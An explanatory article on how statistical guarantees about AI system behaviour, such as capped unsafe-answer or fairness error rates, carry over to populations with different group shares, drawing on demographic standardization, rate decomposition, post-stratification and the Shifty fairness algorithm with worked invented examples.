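# Carrying Behavioral Guarantees Across Populations with Different Group Compositions

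## What does a behavioral guarantee say, and why does it depend on who is in the population?

A behavioral guarantee is a statement that a measured behavior of a system stays within a set limit in a named population, with a stated confidence. For example, a developer might state with 95% confidence that a chat assistant gives unsafe answers to at most 1.5% of the people who use it in one country. The evidence comes from a test in one population, called the source population. Companies and public bodies often then use the system in another country, in a second hospital, or in the same service some years later, when its users have changed. The new population, to which they want to carry the guarantee, is called the target population.

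The two populations may differ in group composition, meaning that they contain the same groups in different proportions. A system that behaves worse toward some groups will have a worse overall record where those groups make up a larger share of the population. Demographers met the same problem with death rates, which are higher in an older population even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. They correct for this with demographic standardization, which weights each group's rate by that group's share of the new population. The same method might extend a guarantee about an AI system to a new population without a new test.

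### The four parts of a guarantee

A behavioral guarantee needs an exact definition of the behavior it measures, including the denominator. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a system that silences intensive-care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, when it scores them as unlikely to be real. Most such alarms are false. The limit applies to the fraction of silenced alarms that are genuine. A clinician might care more about the fraction of genuine alarms that are silenced, which can be very different. Under a 10% limit, the system silenced 10,138 alarms across all test runs, of which 690 were genuine. That is 6.8% of the silenced alarms, which is within the limit, but 16% of the 4,323 genuine alarms.

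The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies fingerprint and face recognition under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which contain all four parts of a guarantee. The limit at the stricter levels is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts by the wrong person may succeed, and this figure must hold at the upper end of an 80% confidence interval. The population is the set of users of the application under evaluation.

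A language model's population is harder to define because it includes questions as well as people. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The confidence intervals for the larger set are wider because they account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the larger set.

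The last part of the guarantee is the confidence level. Suppose an evaluator puts 300 randomly chosen questions to an assistant and gets no unsafe answers. The true rate of unsafe answers could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the probability of getting no unsafe answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The evaluator can therefore report roughly 1% as a 95% upper confidence bound, the highest rate at which so good a result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples with some unsafe answers. Syed and Yasaei use it for their alarms, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the probability that a language model produces harmful output.

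The 95% is a property of the method. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh samples from the same population, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. To support a cap, the bound has to be at or below the limit. A measured rate below the limit is not enough. When Syed and Yasaei chose the most permissive setting whose measured rate met a 5% limit, the rate on new data exceeded the limit in two thirds of runs.

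The computed bound and its assumptions together make up the certificate. One of those assumptions is that the sample came from the population in the statement, and it is easy to lose sight of. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave learning algorithms a general condition of this type:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm a produces from the data, g measures undesirable behavior and is positive when the behavior exceeds the limit, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The formula has no symbol for the population, which enters only through the origin of D and the averages inside g, so the formula looks the same after the population changes. Later algorithms include the target population's group shares explicitly. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness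 Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) describes a disease-prediction model that meets a fairness requirement in one hospital but may violate it in another that serves a different community.

### Why the overall rate moves when nobody's treatment does

Divide a population into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. The within-group rate is how often the behavior occurs among members of one group. Then

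overall rate = sum over groups of (group share × within-group rate)

*ProME* (2026) and *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), two recent papers on training models that perform reliably across groups, start from this decomposition. Both treat a population as a mixture of groups whose proportions can change between training and use while each group itself stays the same.

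In an invented example where the rates are known exactly, an assistant gives unsafe answers to 0.5% of users under 30, 1% of those aged 30 to 59, and 4% of those aged 60 or over.

| Age group | Within-group rate | Source share | Contribution | Target share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | 20% | 0.10% |
| 30 to 59 | 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 40% | 0.40% |
| 60 or over | 4% | 10% | 0.40% | 40% | 1.60% |
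| All users | | 100% | **1.05%** | 100% | **2.10%** |

A cap of 1.5% on the overall rate holds in the source population but fails in the target population, where the rate is twice as high. The system is the same in both populations and treats each age group the same way. More testing in the source population would not have helped, because sampling error did not cause the failure.

The change in the overall rate is the sum over groups of (change in share × within-group rate). In the example, 30 of every 100 users shift from a group with a rate of 0.5% to a group with a rate of 4%, which adds 0.30 × 3.5 = 1.05 percentage points. The overall rate exceeds the cap once about 13 of every 100 users have shifted. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* states that, in general, the effect depends on how far the shares move, how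 much the groups' risks differ and the direction of the move. The overall rate would have risen by only 0.05 points if the two younger groups had traded shares instead, and it would have fallen if the shares had moved toward the young.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds in every population. Calculating the target's overall rate from the source's within-group rates also requires the stable-rate assumption, that within-group rates are the same in both populations. A demographic shift, in the strict sense, changes the group shares but nothing within each group, so it satisfies this assumption by definition. But Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most shifts in practice alter several things at once.

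### Overall caps, group caps and gap caps

A cap on the overall rate limits a weighted average of the group rates, where the weights are the group shares. A cap on the rate in each group, or on the gap between groups, does not involve the shares. In the example, a cap of 5% in every age group holds in both populations. So does a cap of 4 percentage points on the gap between any two age groups, since the largest gap is 3.5 points regardless of the shares.

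If every group meets a cap, the overall rate does too, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. But the overall rate can meet the cap while a group exceeds it. About 6% of the alarms that Syed and Yasaei evaluated came without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Under the 5% limit, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms in this group were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The overall rate met the limit in all three repetitions of the training, but the small group's rate exceeded it in two. The 7.5% is a rough figure because the counts are low and the same alarms recur across repetitions. If both rates held at another hospital, the overall rate there would exceed the cap if about 45% or more of the silenced alarms lacked such a signal.

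Developers settle for overall caps mostly because capping the error rate in every group takes far more data. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) tried to certify an error limit of 10%, with 90% confidence, separately for eight types of user request. The method needed about 120 cases per type. Only one type, with 167 cases, got a guarantee; the other seven had between 32 and 78 each. The paper recommends guaranteeing the overall error rate and monitoring each request type informally. That is reasonable advice for a service with a steady mix of requests, but the formal guarantee then covers only the overall error rate, which changes when the mix does.

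The FIDO Alliance offers an optional limit on error rates within groups. A system must wrongly reject fewer than 6% of genuine attempts in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups, and the test needs at least 245 subjects. At the levels where this option is available, the corresponding overall limit is 5%. The group limit is looser because some groups may have little more than 50 members, so a tighter limit would too often flag a group by chance.

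Another kind of guarantee lies between an overall cap and a cap in every group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) looks for a threshold size above which every subpopulation gets good performance, whatever its composition. In the invented example, the threshold for the 1.5% cap is 55% of the source population. The worst-served 55 of every 100 users are the 10 older users, the 40 in the middle group and 5 of the young, and their combined rate is exactly 1.5%. The target population falls outside this guarantee because 40% of its users are older. The source has only 10 older users in every 100, so a subpopulation with that share can include at most 25 of the 100, which is below the threshold of 55.

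Some group limits do depend on the shares. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require that biometric matching perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the overall population. If the system fails to recognize the right person in 0.6% of attempts overall, the rate in each group may be at most 0.75%. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, this ceiling changes with the group composition. For the invented assistant, the ceiling in the source population would be 1.25 × 1.05%, or about 1.3%, and the oldest group's 4% is far above it. In a service for retirees, with shares of 5%, 20% and 75%, the overall rate would be 3.2% and the ceiling just over 4%, so the same 4% would pass. The guidelines also set fixed overall limits and require testing on a user base substantially similar to the real one, so no guarantee has to be carried over from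 another population.

### The groups compared and the groups that shift

A fairness guarantee compares protected groups, such as men and women. These may also be the groups whose shares change between source and target. Barrainkua and colleagues define demographic shift as a change in the distribution of the protected attribute, and give a change in the proportion of women as an example.

A limit on the difference between two groups' average errors is fairly safe when only the groups' proportions change. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Their algorithm kept the average prediction errors for the two sexes within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%. That difference doesn't depend on the proportion of women, so a university with twice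 as many women would have the same gap if the average error for each sex stayed the same.

Each protected group may also include members of several of the shifting groups, and then the proviso can fail. For example, the invented assistant might treat men and women of the same age alike. If both sexes have age shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, both have an unsafe-answer rate of 1.05% and the gap is zero. In a second population, where the men have those shares but the women's are 20%, 40% and 40%, the women's rate is 2.10% and the gap is 1.05 percentage points, although women fare no worse than men at any age. A cap of half a percentage point on that gap would hold in the first population and fail in the second, even if women made up half the users in both.

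A cap on the rate in every group also depends on who is in the population. The rate for women, for example, is a weighted average across ages and any other characteristics that affect the system's behavior. Changing the share of women in the population doesn't affect whether a cap on their rate holds, but changing which women are in it can.

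## How does standardization predict a rate for a population with different group shares?

Demographers have used standardization since the 1840s, when it came out of a dispute over how to compare the health of English towns.

### Neison's reply to Chadwick

Edwin Chadwick, the English sanitary reformer, judged the health of a place or a social class by the average age of the people who died. In his 1842 report, the average was 17 for laborers in Manchester and 52 for gentry in rural Rutlandshire. Hanley (2002), in *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics*, attributes this choice of measure partly to necessity, because the national registry did not sort deaths by class and so Chadwick had to collect most of the ages from local informants.

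But the average age at death also depends on the ages of the living. A town full of young families has many child deaths, and so a low average, even if its children are as healthy as children anywhere. Chadwick defended the measure before the Statistical Society of London on December 18, 1843. Four weeks later an actuary, F. G. P. Neison, read a reply. The average age at death was 23.19 years in Sheffield and 29.06 in London, but Neison calculated that Sheffield's would have risen to 28.14 with London's mix of ages (quoted in Keiding, 1987, *The Method of Expected Number of Deaths, 1786-1886-1986*). The difference in age structure therefore accounted for about five sixths of the gap.

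Neison added that one could also apply the same death rates to different populations, which is indirect standardization. His earlier calculation is direct standardization. Keiding and Clayton conclude in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2014) that Neison apparently developed both methods over Christmas.

### Direct standardization as a prediction

Direct standardization averages the source's within-group rates with the target's group shares as weights:

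predicted target rate = Σ t_g × r_g

Here t_g is the share of group g in the target, r_g is that group's rate in the source, and Σ means the sum over all groups. For the invented assistant, this gives the 2.10% in the earlier table. The formula does not use the source's shares, so an evaluator can include older users in the test in any proportion, and should include many if they will make up much of the target.

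Most demographers who use this formula want to compare several places or years, not predict a rate, so they weight all of them by the group shares of one agreed standard population. The US National Center for Health Statistics used the population of 1940 for more than 50 years, then switched to the population of 2000, starting with deaths in 1999. A death rate for 1990 calculated with the 1940 weights is not the rate the country had in either year, and is useful only for comparison with other rates that use the same weights. The choice of standard can also change the comparison, and Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher complained in 1915 that people would usually object to any choice.

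Carrying a guarantee to a new population requires weighting each group's rate by that group's actual share of the new population. The result is a prediction that may turn out wrong. A fair comparison requires only that both rates use the same weights, but a prediction also requires the stable-rate assumption, that each group's rate is the same in both populations.

Keiding and Clayton describe an intermediate use. In 1982 the agricultural statisticians P. W. Lane and J. A. Nelder spoke of "predicting" the yield that one crop variety would have had over a whole experimental area. The prediction was about a hypothetical harvest, because no variety was ever going to cover the whole area. A deployed assistant, however, has an overall rate in its target population that its developer can measure.

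The shares and the rates also have to count the same thing. A census gives shares of residents, which may differ a lot from shares of users. Suppose the assistant's rates were per conversation, and each older user held half as many conversations as a user in the other age groups. The age groups' shares of conversations would be 25%, 50% and 25%, and the predicted rate would be about 1.6% instead of 2.1%.

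### Checking the prediction after deployment

Indirect standardization starts from the same within-group rates but produces a number of incidents to expect. If n_g is the number of target users in group g, then

expected incidents E = Σ n_g × r_g

standardized mortality ratio = O / E

where O is the number of incidents that actually occurred. The name has stuck even where nobody dies: *Direct risk standardisation*, a paper on comparing event rates between populations, uses it for events of every kind.

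If the target has 10,000 conversations, one per user, and the three age groups have 2,000, 4,000 and 4,000 users, the expected count is 10 + 40 + 160 = 210. This is the directly standardized rate of 2.10% multiplied by 10,000. *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates*, an appendix on epidemiological rates, therefore rejects the idea of two kinds of standardization, since the only real choice is which population's shares to use as weights. For a guarantee, the practical difference is timing, because the developer predicts the rate before deployment and compares the observed count with the prediction afterwards.

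If 252 incidents occur, the ratio is 252/210 = 1.20. Counts of rare, independent events have a standard deviation of roughly their square root, so the ratio's standard error is about √252/210, or 0.08. The excess of 0.20 is more than two and a half standard errors, which would be hard to explain by chance variation in the target's count.

The developer needs only the total number of incidents and the age distribution of all users, which helps when incident reports are anonymous. Similarly, English birth statistics in the early 1900s did not give the mother's age, so statisticians studying the falling birth rate applied Sweden's 1891 birth rates by age to the women of England.

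The total doesn't show which groups' rates changed, though. The 42 extra incidents could have come from a rise of one fifth in every group's rate, or entirely from users under 30, whose rate would then have gone from 0.5% to 2.6%. Even a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't show that the within-group rates stayed the same. If the rate fell from 4% to 3.5% among older users and rose from 1% to 1.5% in the middle group, the total would still be 210.

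The count also has to be as thorough as in the original test. If reviewers of the deployed assistant caught only 80% of the 252 incidents, they would record about 202. The ratio would be 0.96, so the assistant would seem to do slightly better than predicted.

The standard error of 0.08 is correct only if the expected number is exact, which it rarely is. Suppose the source test covered 2,000 users, of whom 200 were 60 or over. The 4% rate for that group would then be based on 8 incidents and have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Changing the rate by that much changes the expected number by about 55, which is more than the excess of 42. With such a small source test, 252 incidents would be weak evidence that the assistant had become worse.

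Large gaps between expected and observed deaths are easier to interpret. In 1777, William Dale made what Keiding considers the first detailed calculation of this kind. Dale took death rates by age from Edmond Halley's life table for Breslau and applied them to the members of a London annuity society. The table implied 163 deaths over seven years, but only 93 occurred, even though Dale had deliberately biased the expected number downward. Dale attributed the gap to people buying annuities when they expect to live long. The Breslau rates at each age did not hold among people who had selected themselves for good health, and adjusting for age could not correct that.

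Official statistics often also multiply the ratio by the reference population's overall rate. In the example, this gives an indirectly standardized rate of 1.20 × 1.05% = 1.26%. Checking that figure against the 1.5% cap would be a serious mistake, because the assistant's actual rate in the target is 2.52%. The 1.26% is roughly the rate the source population would have if every within-group rate there rose by a fifth.

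### Why two ratios cannot be compared with each other

In 1934 the British statistician Udny Yule objected to the kind of comparison a developer would make by ranking several target populations by their ratios. Suppose that in two countries the assistant now gives unsafe answers to 1% of users under 30, 1% of those aged 30 to 59 and 4% of those aged 60 or over. The only change from the source is that the rate among users under 30 has doubled in both countries.

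| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users under 30 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Users 30 to 59 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Users 60 or over | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected incidents | 210 | 105 |
| Observed incidents | 220 | 130 |
| Ratio | **1.05** | **1.24** |

The assistant treats people of the same age identically in the two countries, but country B has a much higher ratio. Each ratio is an average of the changes in the groups, weighted by each group's share of the expected incidents. Young users account for 5% of the expected incidents in country A and 24% in country B, so the same doubling adds far more to B's ratio. *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates* gives a similar example using deaths among male agricultural workers. Their ratio to national rates is 0.74, while a hypothetical occupation with identical death rates at every age has a ratio of 0.81.

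The ranking can even be reversed. If the rates in country A were 1.1%, 1.1% and 4.1%, A would be worse than B in every age group, but its ratio would be 1.10, below B's 1.24. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) proposed five requirements for a fair measure of hospital mortality. One was that a hospital that does at least as well as another for every patient group, and better for some, should always rank higher. The ratio fails that requirement. It meets only two of the five when the reference rates come from outside data, and none when they come from the hospitals under comparison.

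Roessler and colleagues quote Yule's conclusion that indirect standardization is "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations." Country B's ratio of 1.24 is a valid comparison between what happened in B and what the source's rates would have produced there. The ratios for A and B can be compared with each other if the new rates are the same multiple of the old ones in every group, because then the weights make no difference. Checking this requires incidents broken down by group. A developer who has that breakdown can use direct standardization with one common set of weights, which would show that countries A and B are equal in the first version of the example.

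### Splitting a change into rates and composition

With a breakdown by group, a developer can also find out why an overall rate has changed between two audits. The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the usual method in 1955. Suppose a group has share p₁ and rate r₁ in the first audit, and share p₂ and rate r₂ in the second. Its contribution to the overall rate goes from p₁r₁ to p₂r₂. One can change the rate first and then the share:

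p₂r₂ − p₁r₁ = p₁(r₂ − r₁) + r₂(p₂ − p₁)

Or one can change the share first:

p₂r₂ − p₁r₁ = p₂(r₂ − r₁) + r₁(p₂ − p₁)

Both are exact, and there is no good reason to prefer one order. Kitagawa treated the two populations symmetrically, which amounts to taking the average:

p₂r₂ − p₁r₁ = (r₂ − r₁) × (p₁ + p₂)/2 + (p₂ − p₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2

The sum of the first term over the groups is the rate part of the change, and the sum of the second is the composition part. In the example below, the second audit has more older users, and behavior toward everyone over 30 is somewhat worse. The last two columns are in percentage points.

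| Age group | First audit: share, rate | Second audit: share, rate | Rate part | Composition part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 50%, 0.5% | 30%, 0.5% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 30 to 59 | 40%, 1.0% | 40%, 1.2% | +0.08 | 0 |
| 60 or over | 10%, 4.0% | 30%, 4.5% | +0.10 | +0.85 |
| All users | **1.05%** | **1.98%** | **+0.18** | **+0.75** |

The overall rate has risen by 0.93 points, and about four fifths of that comes from the change in who uses the assistant. The exact split is partly a convention. The worse rates account for 0.13 points with the first audit's shares, 0.23 with the second's, and 0.18 with Kitagawa's method, which takes the midpoint. The choice makes little practical difference here, because restoring the old rates with the new shares would still give an overall rate of 1.75%, above the 1.5% cap.

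A multiplicative version still works if the second audit recorded only its total number of incidents. Keiding and Clayton attribute it to the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen. Dividing the second audit's overall rate, 1.98%, by the 1.75% expected from the old rates gives the standardized mortality ratio, 1.13. Multiplying that by 1.67, the factor for the change in shares, gives 1.89, the ratio of the two overall rates (1.98/1.05).

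The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the additive method to any number of factors and populations. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. For example, race might strongly predict poverty in a regression even though changes in racial composition explain little of the difference in poverty rates between two years. A group with a very high rate adds nothing to the composition part if its share has not changed.

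The rate part does not necessarily come from a change in the assistant, either. If the group aged 60 or over now includes more people in their eighties, and the assistant serves them worst, the group's rate will rise even if the assistant has not changed. Using finer age groups would move that increase from the rate part to the composition part.

### Groups with few observations

Post-stratification is the survey version of direct standardization. Survey researchers often have a sample from the population they want to describe, but it has too many people from some groups and too few from others. They reweight the groups to match known population shares, usually from a census. Equivalently, they can weight each person by their group's population share divided by its sample share. Machine-learning researchers would call this an importance weight.

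In the source test of 2,000 users, the assistant gave unsafe answers to 5 of the 1,000 under 30, 8 of the 800 in the middle group and 8 of the 200 aged 60 or over. To predict the target population's rate, standardization counts each user under 30 as 0.4 of a person, each user in the middle group as 1 and each older user as 4. The 21 users who received unsafe answers then count as 2 + 8 + 32 = 42, which is 2.10% of 2,000. The eight older users among them account for about three quarters of the predicted rate. If two more older users had received an unsafe answer, the prediction would have been 2.5%.

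Finer groups make the stable-rate assumption more believable, but they leave fewer observations in each group. *Introduction to Mister P*, a tutorial on survey adjustment, divides Americans by state, age, gender, ethnicity and education, which makes 50 × 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 12,000 groups for a sample of 5,000 people. Most groups therefore have nobody in the sample, and plain post-stratification has no rate to put into the formula for them.

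The tutorial's solution is multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, which is where "Mister P" comes from. The first step is to fit a regression that predicts each person's answer from their characteristics. In simplified form,

log-odds of the answer = baseline + age effect + ethnicity effect + state effect + …

The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer. The model is multilevel because it treats a set of effects, such as those of the different ethnicities, as draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread it estimates from the data. This keeps small groups from having extreme estimates. If a survey reached only ten Hispanic respondents and none of them supported a policy, an ordinary regression with a separate term for each ethnicity would estimate Hispanic support at zero. The multilevel model pulls that estimate toward the average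 for all ethnicities, more strongly when there are fewer respondents. For a state with no respondents, it relies on the state's region and Republican vote share. The second step is ordinary post-stratification, with the model's predictions in place of the observed rates.

The tutorial tests MRP on a survey that asked almost 60,000 people whether employers should be able to refuse insurance coverage for abortions. In the full survey, 43.4% said yes. A random sample of 5,000 gave 43.1% without adjustment and 43.3% with MRP, so the adjustment made almost no difference nationally. It helped more in states with few respondents, where it brought estimates closer to those from the full survey. The tutorial then draws a deliberately skewed sample with too many older people, men and residents of Republican states. MRP corrected only part of the resulting error.

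Unlike plain post-stratification, the regression assumes that a group with little data resembles other groups in the way the model describes. That assumption is often sensible for public opinion, but it is riskier for a safety limit because the group that matters most may be the one that differs from the rest.

Suppose the source test includes 20 users over 80, and 3 of them get unsafe answers, a rate of 15%. The model predicts 4% from the other groups and gives that prediction the weight of 80 observations, so the combined estimate is (3 + 0.04 × 80)/(20 + 80), or 6.2%. If people over 80 make up a tenth of the target population, they add 1.5 percentage points to its predicted rate under the raw estimate, which is the entire cap, but only 0.62 points under the pooled one. The pooled estimate is better if the three unsafe answers were bad luck, but it is far too low if the assistant really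 does fail very old people. Only more tests with users over 80 could show which is true.

Both forms of post-stratification can adjust only for characteristics recorded in both the sample and the population data. The tutorial's survey data included religion, but its census data did not, so religion could not be used to define the groups. People who described themselves as Middle Eastern had to be placed in "Other" because the census had no matching category. Similarly, an evaluator might find that an assistant gives worse answers to people who write poor English, but could adjust for this only after learning what share of the target population they make up.

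## How does a reweighted rate become a guarantee with a stated confidence?

The predicted rate of 2.10% for the invented assistant is only an estimate. To support a cap on the rate in the target population, the developer also needs an upper confidence bound, which reweighting usually moves further from the estimate.

### Why a small group can dominate the uncertainty

Suppose the source test covers 10,000 users: 5,000 under 30, 4,000 aged 30 to 59 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. It finds 25, 40 and 40 unsafe answers, which gives the same within-group rates as before. If users are independent of each other, the variance of the predicted target rate is

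variance = Σ t_g² × r_g(1 − r_g) / n_g

Here t_g and r_g are the target shares and source rates as before, and n_g is now the group's number of test cases. The part after the multiplication sign is the usual variance of a proportion. The share is squared because multiplying an estimate by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number. The table gives each group's contribution in squared percentage points.

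| Age group | Test cases | Rate | Variance with source shares | Variance with target shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |
| 30 to 59 | 4,000 | 1% | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 60 or over | 1,000 | 4% | 0.0038 | 0.0614 |
| Total | 10,000 | | **0.0103** | **0.0658** |
| Standard error | | | **0.10 points** | **0.26 points** |

The older group's share is four times as large in the target, so its contribution to the variance of the estimate is 16 times as large and makes up 93% of the total. A one-sided 95% bound is roughly the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. The bound is 1.22% in the source, which is below the 1.5% cap, and 2.52% in the target. The test was precise enough for the source, but it could not support even a 2.5% cap in the target, although the predicted rate there is 2.1%. Machine-learning researchers describe the same loss of precision as a smaller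 effective sample size.

More testing helps only if it includes the right groups. Another 5,000 users under 30 would leave the standard error at 0.26 points, while another 1,000 older users would reduce it to 0.19. A developer who knows the target's shares in advance, and roughly knows the rates, can reduce the error further by making each group's number of cases proportional to t_g × √(r_g(1 − r_g)). For the assistant, that means testing about 1,100 young users, 3,000 in the middle group and 5,900 older ones, which keeps the total at 10,000 and lowers the standard error to 0.13 points.

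### Groups with no incidents and groups with no cases

The usual variance formula is unreliable when a group has very few events. *Identifying geographic areas with high disease rates*, which compares methods for finding such areas, gives a common version for standardized rates. It squares each group's weight per case, multiplies the square by the number of events in the group, and adds up the results. A group with no events therefore adds nothing to the variance, however few people it contains.

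Suppose the source test had included only 50 older users. With a true rate of 4%, there is a 13% chance that none of them would get an unsafe answer. In that case, the developer would predict a target rate of 0.50% with an upper bound of 0.61%, when the true rate is 2.10%. An exact bound for the older group alone would allow a rate of up to 5.8% after zero incidents in 50 cases, which would add 2.3 percentage points to the target rate.

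Health statisticians have better methods. Fay and Feuer's *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (1997) treats the standardized rate as a weighted sum of independent counts and approximates its distribution as a gamma. The upper limit allows for one more event in the group where an event has the largest weight. For the test with 50 older users and no incidents among them, the limit is about 2.8%, safely above the true rate. For the test with 1,000 older users, it is about 2.6%, slightly more cautious than the simple calculation.

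Fay and Feuer found that the method is exact when the two populations have the same composition, and conservative in simulations when they differ. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* compared it with three variants and found that, when data were sparse and weights varied widely, the intervals from two of the variants contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence. Fay and Feuer's method was less prone to this problem. A developer faces these conditions when a group is rare in the source population and common in the target.

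If the source test included nobody from a group, that group's rate could be anything up to 100%, whatever interval method is used. Without further assumptions, the bound must therefore include the group's entire share of the target population. An untested group that makes up 1.5% of the target would use up the whole 1.5% cap. The developer can test some members of the group, limit the guarantee to everyone else, or assume that the group resembles one that was tested. Only the last option avoids both further testing and a narrower guarantee, but it makes the certificate depend on an untested assumption.

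### Shifty

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) builds a bound of this kind into a family of learning algorithms called Shifty. Shifty extends the guarantee of Thomas and colleagues to a target population for which the developer knows only the group shares.

The method describes each person by features X, a correct label Y, a protected attribute S and a demographic attribute T. The attribute T defines the groups whose shares change, and it can differ from S. With primes for the target population, the two demographic shift assumptions are

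Pr(T = t) ≠ Pr(T′ = t) for at least one group t

Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) = Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) for every group t

The inequality means only that some group's share has changed. The equality is a strong form of the stable-rate assumption, because it requires the whole distribution of features, labels and protected attributes within each group to stay the same. Every possible model then has stable within-group rates, so the developer can make the assumption before choosing a model.

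The user supplies the data, a measure g of unfair behavior that is positive when the behavior exceeds its limit, a tolerated chance of failure δ, and the target's group shares. Shifty then works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate model on one part. Any training method is allowed, but Shifty's own adds a penalty for models that look likely to fail the later test.
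3. It reweights the other part to the target's group shares.
4. It computes an upper bound on g in the target, with confidence 1 − δ.
5. It returns the model if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The split matters because a model chosen for looking fair on some data usually looks fairer on those data than it really is. The guarantee comes entirely from the test on the held-out part, so a poor candidate can waste the user's time but cannot weaken the guarantee.

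"No solution found" counts as fair, so the guarantee limits how often Shifty returns an unfair model, not the share of returned models that are unfair. If 100 runs produced only ten models and five were unfair, Shifty would still be within its 5% tolerance.

#### The weights

A fairness limit often concerns only some people. A cap on the false positive rate for women, for instance, concerns women whose correct label is negative. Giguere and colleagues write ξ for the condition that a case must meet to count. The weight for group t is its share of the cases that count in the target, divided by its share of those that count in the source. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that the developer can calculate:

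φ(t) = Pr(ξ | T = t) × Pr(T′ = t) / [ Pr(T = t | ξ) × Σₛ Pr(ξ | T = s) × Pr(T′ = s) ]

The sum runs over all groups s. If every case counts, the formula reduces to target share divided by source share, which gives the weights of 0.4, 1 and 4 for the invented assistant.

Now suppose the cap applies only to users who ask medical questions, and that 10% of each younger group and 30% of older users ask them. Older users then make up 25% of those who ask medical questions in the source and 67% in the target, so their weight is 2.67 instead of 4. The other weights are 0.27 for users under 30 and 0.67 for the middle group.

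The proof that these weights work adds one step to the argument for direct standardization. Multiplying and dividing each group's term by its source share turns the sum over groups into a weighted average over source cases.

#### Known shares and shares within intervals

With known shares, the version of Shifty that Giguere and colleagues tested uses the familiar bound from Student's t-test:

upper bound = weighted average + t-quantile × standard deviation of the weighted values / √N

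where N is the number of held-out cases that count. If all 10,000 cases in the invented test were held-out data, the bound would again be about 2.5%. Shifty would return the assistant under a 3% cap, but not under a 2.5% cap.

The t-test is exact only for normally distributed values, and weighted zeros and ones are far from normal. A small group with no incidents makes its result unreliable, as described above. Giguere and colleagues warn that the stated confidence may not hold for very small datasets, and recommend using intervals that do not rely on the normal approximation in those cases.

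Developers rarely know the shares exactly, so Shifty also accepts a lower and an upper limit for each group's share. It searches for the composition within those limits that gives the highest bound and tests the model against that composition. Suppose the target has 10–30% young users, 30–50% in the middle group and 30–50% older users. The worst allowed composition is 10%, 40% and 50%, and its bound is about 3.0%, half a percentage point higher than if the exact shares were known.

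This search requires no extra correction for checking many compositions, because the true composition is one of them and its bound is no higher than the highest one. A model that passes has a guarantee for the whole range at once, because the composition with the highest true rate is a single fixed composition, and the test covers it with the stated confidence. However, the software finds the highest bound by numerical search, which could miss it.

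### The experiments and two attempts to reproduce them

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets. The first, Adult, contains 1994 US census records for 48,842 people, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The fairness limits compared Black and white people while the proportions of men and women shifted. The second was the Brazilian entrance-exam data that Thomas and colleagues had used. The task was to predict whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, and the limits compared men and women while the racial composition shifted. The limits were on demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive decisions, and disparate impact, which compares those rates as a ratio.

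The experiments compared Shifty with the algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, two established fairness methods called Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, and RFLearn, which is designed for fairness under a different kind of population change but provides no guarantees. They used 25 trials and a tolerated failure rate of 5%. Shifty's models stayed within the limits after the shift, while some models from earlier methods broke them, including models from methods whose guarantees apply before the shift.

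Twenty-five trials are too few to confirm a 5% failure rate. An algorithm that failed 11% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all 25. Supporting the 5% figure with 95% confidence would take 59 trials without a failure. The mathematical argument for Shifty is therefore stronger evidence than the trials.

The shift was also artificial. Giguere and colleagues drew the training and target data from the same dataset in different proportions, so the within-group distributions were the same by construction. They did this so that any failure would come from the algorithm and not from a false assumption. This is a sensible way to check the statistics, but it doesn't show how often real populations differ only in their group shares.

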